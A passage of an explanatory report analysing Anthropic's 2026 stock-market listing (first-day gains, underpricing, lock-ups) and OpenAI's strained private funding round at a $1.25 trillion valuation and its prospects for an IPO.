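| Close reported on 3 December | $119.68 | +44% | $2.2 trillion |

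Anthropic's shares closed above their IPO price on the first day, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that worries about AI had pushed American indices to seven-month lows that day. On the second day Anthropic fell 8.5%, which left people who had bought at the first day's opening price down by a fifth. Nvidia and AMD fell further, by about 14% and 13%, but Nvidia was also facing a reported accounting investigation, so its fall doesn't measure investors' view of AI alone.

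Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within days of listing, whereas SpaceX's had taken about a month, but Anthropic's then recovered much faster. By early December, Anthropic's market value had passed the $2 trillion its backers had hoped for, but the company had already sold its shares at the lower offer price.

Part of the recovery came on 30 November, when the shares rose 15.9% and news outlets reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. That shareholders did not panic is only weak evidence that a listed company can be cautious without its share price suffering, because the shares were already rebounding from a wider fall in technology stocks and the delay had not yet hurt any published results.

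#### Money left on the table

Buyers who paid the $83 offer price had gained $14.17 a share by the end of the first day. Across 980 million shares, that is $13.9 billion, which would have gone to Anthropic and the existing shareholders who sold if the offer price had been $97.17. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about*, puts the figure at $14.3 billion. Adding the private placement and the banks' extra shares brings the total to roughly $20 billion, which Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told him was a record.

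The banks charged Anthropic $550 million, or 0.676% of the $81.3 billion. Ritter said that only SpaceX had paid a lower percentage. The discount on the shares cost Anthropic far more than the fee did. Tully notes that banks also profit from commissions paid by the clients to whom they sell discounted shares.

However, nobody knows whether Anthropic could have sold all its shares at $97.17. Trading in relatively few shares sets a first-day price, and a higher offer price would have put off some buyers. The apparent loss also depends on the day chosen. IPO buyers had lost $9.15 a share at the following week's low, when Anthropic seemed to have charged too much, but at the early December price it seemed to have given up about $36 billion on the original 980 million shares.

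#### Shares still to come onto the market

Anthropic restricted share sales less than usual. Ritter called it unique because a large number of shares held by employees and investors had no lock-up at all. Staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Those shares were worth as much as $23 billion, more than a quarter of what the IPO had raised.

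This extra supply makes the first-day rise better evidence of demand than it would be if insiders could not sell, although most employee shares remained restricted. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warned on 2 December that insider sales and later lock-up expiries could decide whether the price stayed above $100. When trading began, the five analysts who rated the shares a buy had an average target of about $116, but the price passed that within two weeks.

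### OpenAI's private round

OpenAI started discussing a new funding round in September, after investors approached it with proposals. Four days after Fortune published the interview in which Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors had offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

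OpenAI then sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to a Financial Times report described in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). By late October it was asking for a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% above its post-money valuation in March. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round, which sources called an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026).

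On 22 October OpenAI told investors that it wanted to finish signing the funding round by the end of the following week, according to a CNBC report summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元* (杨, 2026). It missed that date. On 31 October *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that the target had dropped to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell.

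Friar said the round was still open in early November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). CNBC reported on 12 November that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion in a first close and had given investors more time to commit the rest. The two reports may have counted investors' promises differently, but both figures were well below OpenAI's reduced target.

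One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. This is one person's experience, and wealthy individuals are not the main source of money for a round this size. Still, the Financial Times cited six people familiar with the fundraising, and the extended deadline also suggests that buyers were not eager.

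The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic's IPO price had made investors more cautious. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about five-sixths of Anthropic's, although it had much lower revenue and larger losses. If Anthropic's rise to more than $2 trillion lasts, it should make OpenAI's proposed valuation look more reasonable.

### What the round says about price and safety

By mid-September private investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, so Altman's $1 trillion target alone cannot explain why he ruled out a 2026 IPO. By then he may have been waiting for a higher valuation. OpenAI asked for about $300 billion more than investors offered in September, though it later accepted less than it had first sought.

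A private offer valuing OpenAI above $1 trillion also doesn't prove that public investors would have paid as much. The $11 billion that OpenAI had secured would buy less than 1% of the company, whereas in 2025 it had considered raising at least $60 billion in an IPO. Finding a few buyers at a high price is easier than selling more than five times as many shares at that price. Private investors can also negotiate benefits that public shareholders don't get. For example, OpenAI was discussing a separate deal for computing capacity with the UAE, which may have made investing more attractive to Emirati investors.

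The round fits the safety explanation in one respect, because more private money would let OpenAI operate longer before it needed public shareholders. But at the $63 billion cash burn it expected for 2027, the full $20 billion would last less than four months. The difficulty of raising it also shows how much a private OpenAI still depends on its investors, who would probably be even harder to persuade during a long pause.

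### Whether OpenAI could have listed too

Anthropic's IPO showed that the market had enough money for a second huge technology offering within six months of SpaceX's, which removed one reason to doubt that OpenAI could have listed in 2026. Investors ordered almost five times as many Anthropic shares as the company first sold, leaving more than $300 billion of orders unfilled. Altman told Semafor in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

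However, the order book exaggerates how much money was left for OpenAI. Investors often ask for more shares than they want in a popular IPO because they expect to receive only some of them. Many probably also ordered Anthropic shares for reasons that did not apply to OpenAI, such as Anthropic's roughly break-even operations and large business customers. OpenAI's fundraising is more direct evidence of demand for its shares, and it was going badly in the same weeks. Altman's remark to Semafor was hard to reconcile with that, but he had good reason to sound confident while trying to sell shares.

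Anthropic's share price gives a rough idea of what OpenAI might have been worth in an IPO. The IPO valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. At the same multiple, OpenAI's August run rate of $40 billion would have implied a value of about $880 billion. Excluding the share of Anthropic's revenue that its resellers keep would raise this to between $940 billion and $980 billion, still just short of $1 trillion. OpenAI's larger losses should have lowered the price further, although faster revenue growth after August would have raised it.

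OpenAI's implied value also changed quickly. Using the simpler gross figures, it fell to about $785 billion at Anthropic's low in late November and reached $1.27 trillion in early December. At Anthropic's pace, OpenAI would have listed towards the end of November, so a difference of a week or two could have decided whether Altman got the price he wanted.

OpenAI probably could have gone public in 2026 if it had been willing to accept a valuation below $1 trillion. It might have reached that figure, but Anthropic's success does not show that it would have. Two giant offerings in the same month would have competed for buyers, and the second might have lowered the price of both. OpenAI would also have had to sell shares while AI stocks were falling.

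### OpenAI's plans in December

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. That schedule is more definite than Altman's conditions in September implied, since nobody can predict when society will be ready for the next generation of models. But it fits OpenAI's need for cash and the description of the private round as a bridge to an IPO.

The new private valuation makes that IPO harder to price. On 4 December, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous sale, which leaves the most recent investors with a loss and can damage confidence in the company. In June OpenAI needed a valuation above $852 billion to avoid one. Now that it has sold shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would need to exceed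 that figure, which is considerably more than Altman's original target.

OpenAI may still avoid the trap, because it can grow into the higher valuation and the market's view can change quickly, as Anthropic's rally shows. The Financial Times thought it "too soon to say" that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

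OpenAI may also have to compete with Anthropic's insiders for buyers. If the usual 180-day lock-up applies to the rest of their shares, the insiders can sell them from about mid-May 2027, during the period when OpenAI reportedly plans to list.
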